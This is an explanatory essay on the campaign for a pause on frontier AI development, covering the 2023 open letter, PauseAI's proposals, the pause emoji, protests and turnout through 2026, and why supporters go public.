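# Public support for an AI pause: why people signal it and how others respond

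## What is an AI pause, and how do people show that they support one?

An AI pause is a halt to the training of AI systems more capable than today's. Most people who ask for one want it to cover every country and to last until developers can show that stronger systems are safe. The demand became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months. Since then supporters have signed further statements, marched, fasted and resigned from jobs, and some have put a pause-button emoji (⏸️) beside their names online.

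Companies make AI models by training them. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which computers adjust during training using enormous quantities of text and other data until the model performs well. The largest training runs use thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, such as those behind the leading chatbots. A halt to frontier training would leave finished models in use and would not affect narrow systems, such as software that looks for cancer in medical images.

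### What people mean by a pause

Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, said in a 2024 interview with The Inside View (*Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*) that she wants an "indefinite global pause" on developing AI more advanced than what already exists, ideally under a treaty like the one on nuclear non-proliferation. By "indefinite" she means without an end date. She said she would stop campaigning if somebody solved the safety problem, and that if fifty years of pause brought no progress, the case for stopping development altogether would be clearer.

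PauseAI, a separate organisation that the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma started in Utrecht in May 2023, has worked the idea up into a draft policy. PauseAI (2024) proposed a treaty for all UN member states and an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency would have to approve new training runs above a certain size (a billion parameters is the example given) and every deployment. A stricter rule would apply to general systems more powerful than GPT-4, the model that OpenAI released in March 2023: nobody could train one without a guarantee of its safety. A system would fall under that rule if it met any one of these tests:

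- more than 10^12 parameters;
- more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) in training;
- expected capabilities beyond those of GPT-4.

Inspectors would look for secret training runs by tracking chips, visiting data centres, monitoring energy use and encouraging whistleblowers.

Four months later PauseAI (2025) revised the text to call for a "temporary pause" on the most powerful general systems, and changed the capability test to an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects. GPT-4 had scored about that, so the threshold stayed roughly the same while companies went on to train more capable systems. By 2026 a literal reading would forbid companies to repeat training runs they had finished long before. Elmore's wording avoids this problem because what "currently" refers to changes as the frontier advances. Although the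 revised text calls the pause "temporary", both versions allow for the possibility that nobody ever solves the alignment problem of getting an AI system to do reliably what people intend, in which case PauseAI would never permit the training.

The 2023 open letter made a more modest request, asking for a pause of at least six months on training anything more powerful than GPT-4. A fixed term avoids an argument about what would count as safe, but development can resume when it expires, even if nobody has learned anything. Few signatories seem to have expected the pause to happen. In *Why They're Worried* (2023), a study based on interviews with signatories, no interviewee had strong confidence that the pause was realistic, and one doubted that any signatory expected a six-month pause to happen.

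People use these terms loosely. A marcher quoted in Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* wanted an "immediate moratorium" on training the largest systems until people could do it safely, which amounts to Elmore's open-ended halt. People also disagree about when a pause should start. Elmore credits the blogger Scott Alexander with the term "surgical pause", for a halt that begins when it would do the most good. The idea appeals because researchers could keep learning from stronger models until then. Elmore thinks it is unworkable because nobody knows where the danger begins, and anyone who did know would already have solved much of the problem. She also complained that the term had made her job harder, since people kept asking why she didn't campaign for a surgical pause instead.

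Companies use "pause" for something smaller. A developer can stop its own training for a few days or weeks, for instance while it investigates a safety failure, and resume when its managers are satisfied, even if its competitors do nothing. An agreement among companies would go further. Chan and O'Brien (2026), in *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*, reported that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had proposed that the leading firms work out a coordinated way to pause if the risks grew. PauseAI, in its *Theory of Change*, expects that no single company or country will pause, because each stands to gain too much money or power by being first. The group therefore hopes for an international agreement, and cites the treaties against blinding laser weapons and ozone-destroying CFCs as precedents.

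Some people who publicly call for a pause would accept less, but they deliberately keep their demand simple. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a statement of the group's strategy, says that a movement needs "one clear, defensible demand". PauseAI organises around the pause, but the constituency it hopes to build would support any serious safety policy. Elmore described a similar approach for her own organisation. She said she would be very happy with a compromise that merely slowed development, such as a licensing scheme for hardware, but that she seldom discusses compromises in public because listeners come away thinking she is advocating them.

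### The pause symbol

The pause symbol is the emoji ⏸️, two upright bars, often inside a square. According to *Pause Button Emoji*, a page in an online character reference, it entered the Unicode standard in 2014. That was long before the campaign began, and most people still know the symbol as the button on a media player. Supporters usually add it to the end of their display name on X or another site, so that it appears beside everything they post. In October 2026 Elmore was commenting on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement, as "Holly Elmore ⏸️ 🔸". (The orange diamond marks a pledge to give part of one's income to charity.) Organisations use the symbol too, as PauseAI US (2025) did in its Bluesky display name.

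Nobody seems to have recorded who first used the emoji in this way. One early trace is the 2024 interview with Elmore, a live audio conversation on Twitter, now X. The host mentioned "the pause emoji" and "the stop emojis" without explaining them, so he presumably expected his listeners to know what he meant. Older posts on the EA Forum don't show when people adopted the emoji, because the site puts an author's current name on everything they have written there. For example, the list of posts in EA Forum's *PauseAI* shows Elmore's name with the symbol on an article that was already more than a year old. Not every supporter adds the emoji to their name. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI in the UK, and Meindertsma, under the username "joepio", both appear in the same list without it.

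There is no sign of an organised call to adopt the emoji either. In April 2026 PauseAI's *Take action* page suggested many actions, including emailing politicians, joining protests, handing out flyers, signing petitions, buying merchandise and posting about AI risk on social media, but it did not mention the emoji. People may have copied it from one another. No reliable count of its users exists.

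A related sign is the stop button ⏹️, a plain square, which EmojiGuide's *Stop Button Emoji* also dates to 2014. The closest explanation of how it differs from ⏸️ comes from the same 2024 conversation, in which the host placed a "Butlerian Jihad" (the revolt against thinking machines in the novel *Dune*) close to the stop emoji. On that reading, ⏸️ allows development to resume later, while ⏹️ means stopping it permanently or for a very long time. The distinction is not sharp. Elmore prefers the word "pause", but when Alexander sorted the positions in the debate, she asked him to list her under "stop" because of how he had divided them. A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay on the EA Forum, also said that the AI safety writer Rob Bensinger would ideally want a full stop.

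The other sign is the red octagon 🛑. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* describes it as "widely used among Stop AI supporters". Stop AI is a smaller group that wants to ban artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded it in 2024 after PauseAI's leadership refused to let them take illegal direct action. Readers who know this history may see the octagon as a hint about tactics as well as policy. The two bars are less informative, since someone who displays them may want a treaty, a six-month break or just a slower pace.

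### What the different acts cost

Adding an emoji is free and takes seconds. The risk, if any, is that colleagues, employers and strangers will think less of the person, and a student may have less to fear from that than somebody looking for work at an AI company. Petitions are nearly as quick, and PauseAI's *Get Involved* page lists five of them among the things a person can do in five minutes. A signature is usually only counted in a total, whereas a photograph publicly links a recognizable person to the cause, as when the philosopher Emile Torres, a critic of the effective altruism movement, posted one in a "Stop AI" t-shirt.

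People who sign an open letter make their names, and often their job titles, visible to journalists and employers. More than 30,000 people signed the 2023 letter calling for an AI pause. However, few of the people interviewed for *Why They're Worried* said they had signed because they agreed with all or even most of the text.

Joining a march takes half a day and means being seen, which some people mind more than the lost time. Elmore said that many in the technology world find protest embarrassing, and that a thin turnout would mortify them. About 300 people were present at the peak of a march past AI company offices in London in February 2026, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’ A nascent AI protest coalition*, and the organisers counted 500 over the whole day. A headcount at a march like this one measures unease about AI better than support for a pause, because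 not all the marchers were asking for one. PauseAI had organised the event with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants citizens' assemblies to decide how AI should develop, and one musician in the crowd favoured licences for legitimate uses.

Some people go further than marching, but they are fewer, and they risk or give up much more. In February 2025 police arrested three Stop AI protesters, including Reichstadter, who had blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. That September he was one of three people who went on hunger strike outside AI companies. Protesters who are arrested can face a trial and a criminal record, and hunger strikers endanger their health. Only people who work in the industry can resign from it, and they lose their salary and whatever influence they had over the work.

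The order is only approximate, because money, time, reputation and physical risk are hard to compare. Three of the marchers who spoke to reporters at a later London protest in 2026 gave only their first names. A researcher who posts every day under a full name and a pause symbol may be taking a greater professional risk than those marchers did, with far less effort.

### The groups that respond

The AI safety community consists of researchers, funders and writers who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. In Elmore's account, it spent at least ten years looking for technical solutions and trying to influence the people building AI, rather than campaigning for a pause, because it believed that politicians and the public would not listen. Many of its members came through effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good and that supplied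 much of the field's early money and staff. Elmore did too, and has since become one of effective altruism's sharper critics.

Accelerationists want AI to advance faster. Like supporters of a pause, many of them show their position publicly, by putting "e/acc", short for effective accelerationism, in their display names. AI ethics scholars study the harm that AI does to people and the environment now. They share the pause campaigners' distrust of AI companies but often reject their priorities. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) recounts that virtually all critics of the 2023 pause letters thought the letters neglected AI's present-day problems.

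A pause would interrupt the work of AI company staff. Some of them took their jobs because they were worried about AI and hoped to make it safer from inside, and they still have friends in common with activists and go to the same parties. Elmore asked her listeners to imagine climate campaigners and oil executives socializing like that, and said this confuses the public about how dangerous the insiders think AI is.

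## How did the demand grow from an open letter to street marches?

### The letter of March 2023

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, called for an immediate pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The institute wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include every important developer. Companies and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. If the companies could not arrange a pause quickly, the letter called on governments to impose a moratorium.

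The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published at the end of March, said that a pause would affect only the few companies able to train such models, and that other research and products already on the market could continue. It cited the precedent of recombinant DNA, where scientists voluntarily stopped certain experiments and then met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to agree on rules. The institute's staff admitted that the measures proposed in the letter would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". They hoped that competing companies would use the pause to talk, and that the letter would build political will for the rest.

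The threshold was hard to apply. The staff suggested judging a system's power by the computation used to train it and pausing training runs above some level, but they didn't name a level. OpenAI had kept GPT-4's size and training computation secret, so nobody outside the company knew how much computation would put a rival system over the threshold.

On 29 March Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. Two days later the institute counted over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors. Longterm Wiki's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an entry in an online reference work, gives a total of 33,705 signatures. The total is somewhat uncertain because somebody shared the letter on social media before its official release, and pranksters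 added people who had never signed. The institute then tightened its checks, but it vouched only for the names at the top of the list. Its staff wrote the letter after consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits, and the other signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign.

No leading company announced a pause during the six months, and no government ordered one. In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was not yet training GPT-5, but he criticised the letter and did not commit to a pause. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4. In July Musk, probably the best-known signatory, launched an AI company, xAI. Nobody released a model clearly stronger than GPT-4 before the six months ended. A pause would have looked much the same to anyone watching only product launches,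 which shows why the institute had asked for one that outsiders could verify.

The letter had more effect on what people were willing to say. In the same week, the Center for AI and Digital Policy asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. It ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but included no demand that anyone stop.

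### PauseAI takes the demand outdoors

PauseAI began in May 2023, during the six months for which the letter had proposed a pause. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold to start it, and the group's first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Microsoft was then OpenAI's largest investor, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act there. The letter had asked for a fixed term, but PauseAI wanted companies to stop frontier development until somebody could prove it safe. It also wanted the technology kept under democratic control.

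The British group began with two people. One of them, Joseph Miller, told the London journalist Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, that Alistair Stewart called a protest outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023 and only Miller came. By that autumn, supporters in several countries were coordinating. The newsletter *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023) carried news of international protests on 21 October and an invitation to another on 1 November at Bletchley Park, where the British government was holding the first AI Safety Summit.

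PauseAI timed protests to coincide with later summits. In May 2024, ahead of the Seoul summit, it organised protests in thirteen countries, including the US, Brazil, Germany, Australia and Norway. When France hosted the next summit in February 2025, supporters in Kenya and the Democratic Republic of Congo also took part. Summits bring together ministers, company heads and reporters, and a dozen small protests around one can become a single news story. PauseAI also targeted companies directly, gathering outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in February 2024.

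PauseAI gives no attendance figures for any of these events. It describes a June 2025 protest, again outside Google DeepMind in London, as its biggest up to then, and Transformer put the crowd at a few dozen. If both are right, no earlier PauseAI protest in a single place drew more than that. The 2024 protests in thirteen countries are therefore evidence of how widely the group had spread, but weak evidence of how many people it could bring out. The June protest was also about something narrower than a pause, since PauseAI was accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its own safety commitments.

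PauseAI has grown more visibly as an organisation than in the size of its crowds. It now lists leaders in thirteen countries, including Canada, Nigeria and Serbia. One of them is Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, which is independent. It is hard to say how fast PauseAI US has grown. In 2026, people from PauseAI turned out in San Francisco as part of larger coalitions that a newer group had assembled.

### From a pause to a prohibition

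In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, California. They argue that building superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at essentially all mental work, with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, and they ask governments to agree to stop developing it worldwide. Yudkowsky had declined to sign the 2023 letter because he thought it asked for too little.

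The Future of Life Institute's own position moved in the same direction. On 22 October 2025 it published the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives the full text. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports the step.

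The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* counted more than 1,000 experts and public figures among the early signatories, including Prince Harry and the computer scientists Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. By that evening the Future of Life Institute claimed over 15,000 signatures. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* later reported more than 50,000 and described the signatories as a bipartisan coalition. They ranged from Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, to Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist. The short text probably helped. People had signed the long letter of 2023 while disagreeing with much of it, and a single sentence leaves less to object to. The drafters said they wanted the signatures to create "common knowledge" of how many experts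 and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence.

One signatory stressed in Asia Times that this was a global ban, not another temporary pause. The Statement does go much further than the letter on duration. The ban has no end date, and even if scientists were satisfied that a system was safe, they would still need the public's agreement, which the letter did not require. But the ban is narrower in scope. Training a model somewhat stronger than GPT-4 would have broken the 2023 pause, whereas under the Statement companies could keep improving their models as long as none amounted to superintelligence. By October 2025 several companies had long passed GPT-4, and a ban on a distant goal was easier to support than a halt to products people were using. The weakness is that nobody can say in advance which training run would produce superintelligence.

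### The marches of 2026

The next change of wording came from San Francisco, where Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher who had joined the hunger strikes of 2025, organised a march under the name Stop the AI Race in March 2026. The march went from Anthropic's offices to OpenAI's, then xAI's. Financial Express' *Stop AI Race* (2026) quotes the group's single demand from its website: the head of every major AI company must publicly commit to pausing frontier development if every other major company in the world credibly does the same.

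This is a conditional pause, and it addresses the excuse companies most often give, that stopping alone would hand the lead to a competitor. An executive who makes the commitment gives up nothing until all the others have made it too, so refusing becomes harder to explain. The group cites a January interview in which a Bloomberg journalist asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, about a collective pause and he replied, "I think so." The condition also makes the commitment weak, because a single company anywhere can release all the others by refusing. Somebody would also have to decide which companies count as major and whose promises are credible. The 2023 letter also called for a pause that included all key actors, but it called on companies to stop immediately and on governments to step in if they didn't.

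Not all coverage of the march mentioned the condition. Futurism wrote that the protesters wanted "a complete stop to AI development". Trazzi put the turnout at nearly 200 and called the march the biggest AI safety protest in US history.

He marched again on Saturday 11 July, from OpenAI to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. rf-news' *San Francisco*, an article in a German left-wing paper, lists PauseAI, Stop AI, QuitGPT, AI Action and Evitable among the groups behind the event, and says the police closed streets for the marchers. By then the organisers had added a political demand to the one they made of companies. According to Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*, which draws on the San Francisco Chronicle, Trazzi's organisation wanted an international agreement to pause the training of more powerful frontier models,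 including in China. Under its proposal, people could keep using existing systems, and researchers would move to narrower applications and safety.

Accounts of the size of the July march differ widely. Hunter (2026), who covered it in person for the local news site Mission Local, wrote of "hundreds" in *Photos*. Hindustan Times cited the Chronicle's figure of over 200, while rf-news reported about 350 and Financial Express about 400.

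The subject became front-page news in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning and the heads of the leading companies began to talk about slowing down. PauseAI UK protested at the gates of Downing Street on 15 September, and Foot reported that tens of thousands of people had signed up to its campaign within days. Two days later Stop the AI Race marched in San Francisco again. Its organisers had picked the last day of Dreamforce, a technology conference that brought around 43,000 people to the city and had Altman, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Nvidia's Jensen Huang among its speakers. Africanews reported a turnout of "dozens" in *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026), and the local television reporter Torrez (2026) reported about two dozen in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*.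 The marchers wanted a pause until stronger safeguards and international rules existed. They urged company staff to quit, and ended at City Hall by asking the mayor and supervisors to declare a local AI state of emergency.

### The walkout and the word "freeze"

On Tuesday 20 October a much broader alliance took up the demand, now called a freeze, in the National Walkout to Freeze AI. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) describes the organiser, Irreplaceable, as a non-profit launched in August by climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions. KQED reports that the walkout took place in 50 US cities and college campuses, while UA.News' *More than 50 US cities protest against AI development*, relaying France 24, reports more than 50 cities.

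Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists eighteen partners, including the climate group Sunrise Movement, Women's March, the union National Nurses United, the consumer group Public Citizen, Food & Water Watch, Gen-Z for Change, Voters of Tomorrow, the feminist group UltraViolet, Make the Road States, 18 Million Rising, Popular Democracy in Action and Climate Defenders. The list also includes Stop the AI Race and Evitable, but not PauseAI or PauseAI US. For most of these organisations AI is one issue among several, and they brought their own members and reasons. Irreplaceable combined these reasons with the fear of extinction. It quoted employees of Anthropic and OpenAI who think AI might kill everyone, Altman on the danger of losing control of the future, and Amodei on the need to slow down. Below these quotes, it complained about lost jobs, stolen work, surveillance and damage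 to the climate.

The word "freeze" comes from the campaign against nuclear weapons. Irreplaceable recalls the million people who filled New York's Central Park on 12 June 1982, and credits them with making the US and Soviet governments step back. The comparison fits in one respect, because the nuclear freeze would have left existing arsenals in place and stopped both sides from adding to them, much as a halt to training leaves finished models in use. But Irreplaceable credits the marchers too readily. The two governments did not agree to scrap a whole class of missiles until 1987, and historians still disagree about how much the marchers contributed.

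Local organisers meant different things by "freeze". One in Boston told Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026) that development should stop until there were stronger safety measures and public oversight, while the president of the state teachers' union asked for "educators, not ed-tech". The leader of the Denver rally wanted a statewide moratorium and real limits on data centres, according to Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins*. A state legislature can refuse permission for a data centre, but it has no power over a training run in another state, let alone in China. The freeze was therefore a larger demand than the conditional pause, because it did not depend on rivals agreeing, but in some places it was also a more local one. The condition for ending it had changed too. In 2023, the letter's pause would have ended on a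 set date and PauseAI's with a proof of safety. The freeze that KQED reported would last until the public and Congress had set limits on the technology, and legislators could do that without anyone having solved the technical problem.

The London march of Saturday 21 November returned to the older demand. PauseAI UK led it from the BBC to Downing Street, and Anews' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) reported "hundreds" of marchers. Placards read "Just don't build AGI" and "AI is an extinction threat". The marchers who talked to Yeni Şafak spoke of extinction and loss of control, and did not raise the walkout's concerns about water or schools. Pull the Plug, PauseAI's partner in the February march, called its own march for 5 December, also starting at the BBC. In *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, the group invites people to join a climate,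 anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc. It asks for regulation and democratic oversight but does not mention a pause.

### What the turnout figures can show

| Date | Place and organiser | Turnout | Whose count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | London, PauseAI UK | 2 | Miller, one of the two, speaking to Foot |
| June 2025 | London, PauseAI | a few dozen | Transformer |
| February 2026 | London, PauseAI and Pull the Plug | about 300 at the peak; 500 over the day | estimate in Transformer; Pull the Plug |
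| March 2026 | San Francisco, Stop the AI Race | nearly 200 | Trazzi, the organiser |
| 11 July 2026 | San Francisco, Stop the AI Race and allies | over 200; about 350; about 400 | San Francisco Chronicle, through Hindustan Times; rf-news; Financial Express |
| 17 September 2026 | San Francisco, Stop the AI Race | about two dozen; "dozens" | Torrez; Africanews |
| 20 October 2026 | San Francisco, Irreplaceable (one of about 50 sites) | about two dozen | KQED |
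| 21 November 2026 | London, PauseAI UK | "hundreds" | Anews |

Protest attendance rose between 2023 and early 2026. Counting errors can't plausibly explain an increase from a few dozen people to 300, and campaigners in both London and San Francisco went from holding small protests to marching through the streets.

The 2026 crowd figures don't show a trend. The large San Francisco march in July was about the same size as the one in March by the Chronicle's count, but twice as large by Financial Express's. The September and October crowds there were far smaller, even though public attention to AI risk was higher than in the spring. This doesn't necessarily mean that support had collapsed, since both protests took place on working days. In October people could also choose among some fifty sites, so the two dozen who gathered outside one office are a poor guide to the national total. Without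 knowing how many people came elsewhere, we can't tell whether the September figure reflects a decline or whether the walkout's fifty cities amounted to a mass movement.

PauseAI UK says in *One year of PauseAI UK*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that its protests double in size about every seven months. A reader calculated that the 300 marchers of February 2026 should become 600 by October, and at that rate the November march should have drawn about 700. The best available count for November is "hundreds", which fits either 300 or 700, so it cannot confirm or refute the claim. The starting figure is also doubtful, because the 300 in February included people brought by Pull the Plug, while the November march was PauseAI UK's own.

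The table also leaves out most of what supporters did. Small protests often go unreported, while organisers have an incentive to publicise record turnouts, which were easy to achieve when the record was 200 people. Most people who sign their name to the demand have so far been unwilling or unable to join a protest. The Statement on Superintelligence has more than 50,000 signatures, and tens of thousands of sign-ups were reported in Britain in September 2026, but a London march two months later drew hundreds.

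## What reasons do supporters give for going public?

The best direct evidence about supporters' motives comes from people who signed the 2023 letter, who far outnumber those who have ever marched. In April and May 2023, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two computer science students at MIT, asked early signatories why they had signed. For their course paper, *Why They're Worried*, they emailed 143 people: the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. Thirty-seven contributed, some through an online form, and the students spoke with 21 signatories.

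This sample doesn't represent everyone who signed. Most of the people quoted were academics or technologists, the Future of Life Institute had personally approached many of the early signatories, and about three-quarters of the people the students wrote to did not contribute. The students acknowledged that they deliberately left out experts who had refused to sign. The paper was not peer-reviewed. The interviewees read and approved what it said about them, which makes misquotation less likely but also gave them a chance to make their reasons sound better.

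### Signing without expecting a pause

The interviewees doubted that a pause was realistic, and some also disagreed with the letter itself. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, disagreed with "almost every line". Another signatory had not read all of it. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, said he didn't want OpenAI or any other company to stop what it was doing, but wanted regulators to be able to inspect training data and methods.

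A large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. Most mentioned lost jobs. Others worried about misinformation, the power of a few companies, or the treatment of poorly paid content moderators in Kenya. By contrast, James Koppel, a software researcher, thought that even a 1% chance of AI wiping out humanity was reason enough not to build it. They shared the belief that development was moving too fast.

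Most interviewees treated the letter as a way to get somebody's attention, and some signed without expecting, or even wanting, its demand to be met. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought it gave "some cover to companies for being cautious", since a firm that wanted to slow down could now point to it. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, had regulators in mind, and said that they would make a difference but a thousand signatures would not. Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave predictably in new situations, would have been happy with public attention and proposals for regulation even if the moratorium failed. Ricardo Baeza-Yates thought both the request and the reasons were wrong, but saw that the famous names at the top could give the letter a large public impact.

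Most of these interviews took place about a month after the letter came out. By then people knew that it had attracted enormous press coverage and that no company had paused. Someone who had hoped for a pause in March could, by late April, sincerely remember having wanted attention all along, and the study has no way to detect this. But admitting that you signed a letter you hadn't finished reading is unflattering, so the interviewees were not simply trying to look good.

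If these signatories are at all typical, many people who signed the letter wanted caution, regulation or a public argument, and would not necessarily have voted for a halt. The number of signatures may therefore overstate support for a halt.

### Winning the policy, or making it possible to discuss

Activists have usually thought harder than signatories about what they want their public acts to achieve. In early 2023 Holly Elmore was studying wild animal welfare at Rethink Priorities, a think tank with roots in effective altruism. She told The Inside View that polls published around the time of the pause letter showed "wild support" for regulating AI. That seemed to remove the AI safety community's old objection to campaigning, so she assumed its members would start. They were less keen than she expected, and she ended up campaigning herself.

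That July she asked for $85,000 on Manifund, a website where donors fund individual projects. The budget included $50,000 for six months' salary in the San Francisco Bay Area, with the rest for travel, events and a reserve. She said she wanted to create enough public pressure to pass laws that would slow or stop AGI development. She hoped to build a body of voters who, like the average environmentalist, are not experts but understand the outline of the problem and give their movement political weight.

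A more modest aim in the same request was to shift the Overton window, the range of policies that people can propose in public without seeming extreme. Elmore thought the debate wrongly started by requiring campaigners to show that they had a right to interfere with AI companies. She wanted companies to have to show that a product was safe before being allowed to continue.

A protester can aim both to win a treaty and to widen what politicians can say, but these aims imply different tests of success. Years of protest have produced no treaty, so by the first test they have failed so far. They may still have widened what politicians can say, even though every government has refused a pause. Around the end of 2025 Elmore, in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, complained that her critics saw only the treaty test, and argued in the comments that her strategy "works at all doses" because a shift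 in opinion also helps weaker safety measures. She may be right, but the argument makes the strategy hard to evaluate, because almost any rise in public worry about AI can count in its favour, whether or not protesters caused it.

Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK explained why he protests in a spring 2024 essay, "Why I'm doing PauseAI". He argued that few alignment researchers expected to have a robust solution by the time companies trained GPT-6, so the world needed a backup plan. Protest suited him because it didn't require new ideas, as technical research does, or anyone's permission, as work inside government does. In *Joseph Miller's Quick takes*, he was still recommending the essay to undecided readers before the international protests of February 2025.

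In reply to a reader, Miller guessed that GPT-5 had roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction. He said he could accept about that much risk from each new generation of GPT, given the benefits of AI, so he would have been content to see OpenAI release GPT-5 and then pause. Another reader pointed out that a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800,000 expected deaths. Miller's threshold is looser than the guarantee of safety that PauseAI asks for, but he stressed that the group's members don't have to agree on such things.

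He protested early because he expected a moment when many people would realise that AI was about to take their jobs, and he wanted an organisation to exist by then. He also reasoned that one more person makes the most difference when a protest is tiny. This explains why someone would stand outside an office with a handful of others without expecting the company to change course.

### Letting other people know

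The Statement on Superintelligence was meant to create common knowledge. Individual supporters seldom give that reason for going public, though some come close. Elmore told donors on Manifund that she hoped to give policymakers "pressure or permission", and permission here means showing politicians who already have doubts about AI that voters share them. Reiner's remark about cover for cautious companies follows the same logic.

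The clearest description comes from a reader of *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*. Several other readers told Elmore that her angry tone was driving away potential allies, but this one disagreed. The reader wrote that for people who still cared about effective altruism's causes but were tired of its institutions, a blunt post like hers meant that "there are others out there who you could meet and organize with". The comment describes the post's effect on one reader, but it doesn't show that Elmore wrote the post for that purpose.

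### Honesty, duty and company

Some supporters go public for reasons that don't depend on whether it works. In 2026 PauseAI US held PauseCon, a conference in Washington where volunteers learned to lobby, visited congressional offices and protested in front of the Capitol. The organisers told them to state their real concerns frankly. One participant, who had worked on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* but attended in a personal capacity, wrote afterwards that an experience at fifteen had taught him to speak with urgency when something awful is happening. He was proudest of a young man who went into his representative's office with shaking hands and said what he believed. His main reason for going didn't depend on how well the meetings went, which he found hard to judge because it is a staffer's job to make visitors feel heard.

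Honesty also influenced what Elmore chose to campaign on. She thought campaigners could present "pause until it's safe" to the public without distorting it, but she did not think this was true of alignment research, which is harder to explain.

In *Holly Elmore*, a short profile from the Future of Life Institute, Elmore says that "deep in my bones I feel it is my duty" to help protect sentient creatures. Duty alone would not have led her to protest, since someone with the same sense of duty could study alignment or give money. She chose protest because, after the pause letter, she saw it as an approach that nobody was trying.

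Some supporters also enjoy being among people who agree with them. The PauseCon participant had never been to a protest before. This one attracted little attention from passers-by, but he judged it worthwhile, partly because it strengthened the sense among those present that they were the kind of people who stand up together. He also enjoyed the social events and went home feeling hopeful and proud. Miller's essay lists the chance to meet "interesting, unusual people" among the attractions of a PauseAI protest. Elmore, however, wrote that nobody in PauseAI is there "for an in-group or glory or an easy life". The two men's accounts suggest that this is too strong, at least about the in-group, although people can enjoy a group's company without having joined for it.

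Reporters quoted many marchers in 2026, but those quotes rarely explain why people marched. Reporters tend to ask marchers what they fear, and rarely what they think a march will accomplish. We therefore know that their worries range from extinction to data centres, but very little about why they chose to march rather than write to a legislator or do nothing.

### One person, several reasons

Elmore has given at least four of these reasons: the law, the Overton window, duty and the need for an honest message. She stresses different reasons to different audiences. On Manifund, she wrote to potential donors mostly about strategy. When the Future of Life Institute asked why she cared, she cited duty. She wrote to her former colleagues in effective altruism that the community had made her choose between it and doing the right thing.

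All of these reasons may be true, but people can be sincere and still misjudge their own motives. The 2023 funding request contains a more ordinary explanation. While working at Rethink Priorities, Elmore had come to doubt that wild animal welfare was a promising cause, so when the idea of a pause suddenly became respectable and she felt inspired by it, she was "ready to pivot". By the end of 2025 she was writing that PauseAI had forced her to quit her job. Both statements could be true, since she could have been dissatisfied with her job and also unable to combine it with campaigning. But the later one leaves out the dissatisfaction, so on its own it makes her move look like a pure sacrifice.

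### Vanity, tribe or conviction?

Displaying a pause symbol takes so little effort that people may reasonably suspect it is mainly a way to show friends which side someone is on. Protest raises a similar suspicion. Elmore said that many people in technology see it as a "blue tribe" habit, meaning something left-leaning Americans do.

We can't observe motives, but we would expect someone who mainly wanted approval to stop supporting a pause when it required personal sacrifice, drop the cause when it went out of fashion, and avoid work that nobody sees.

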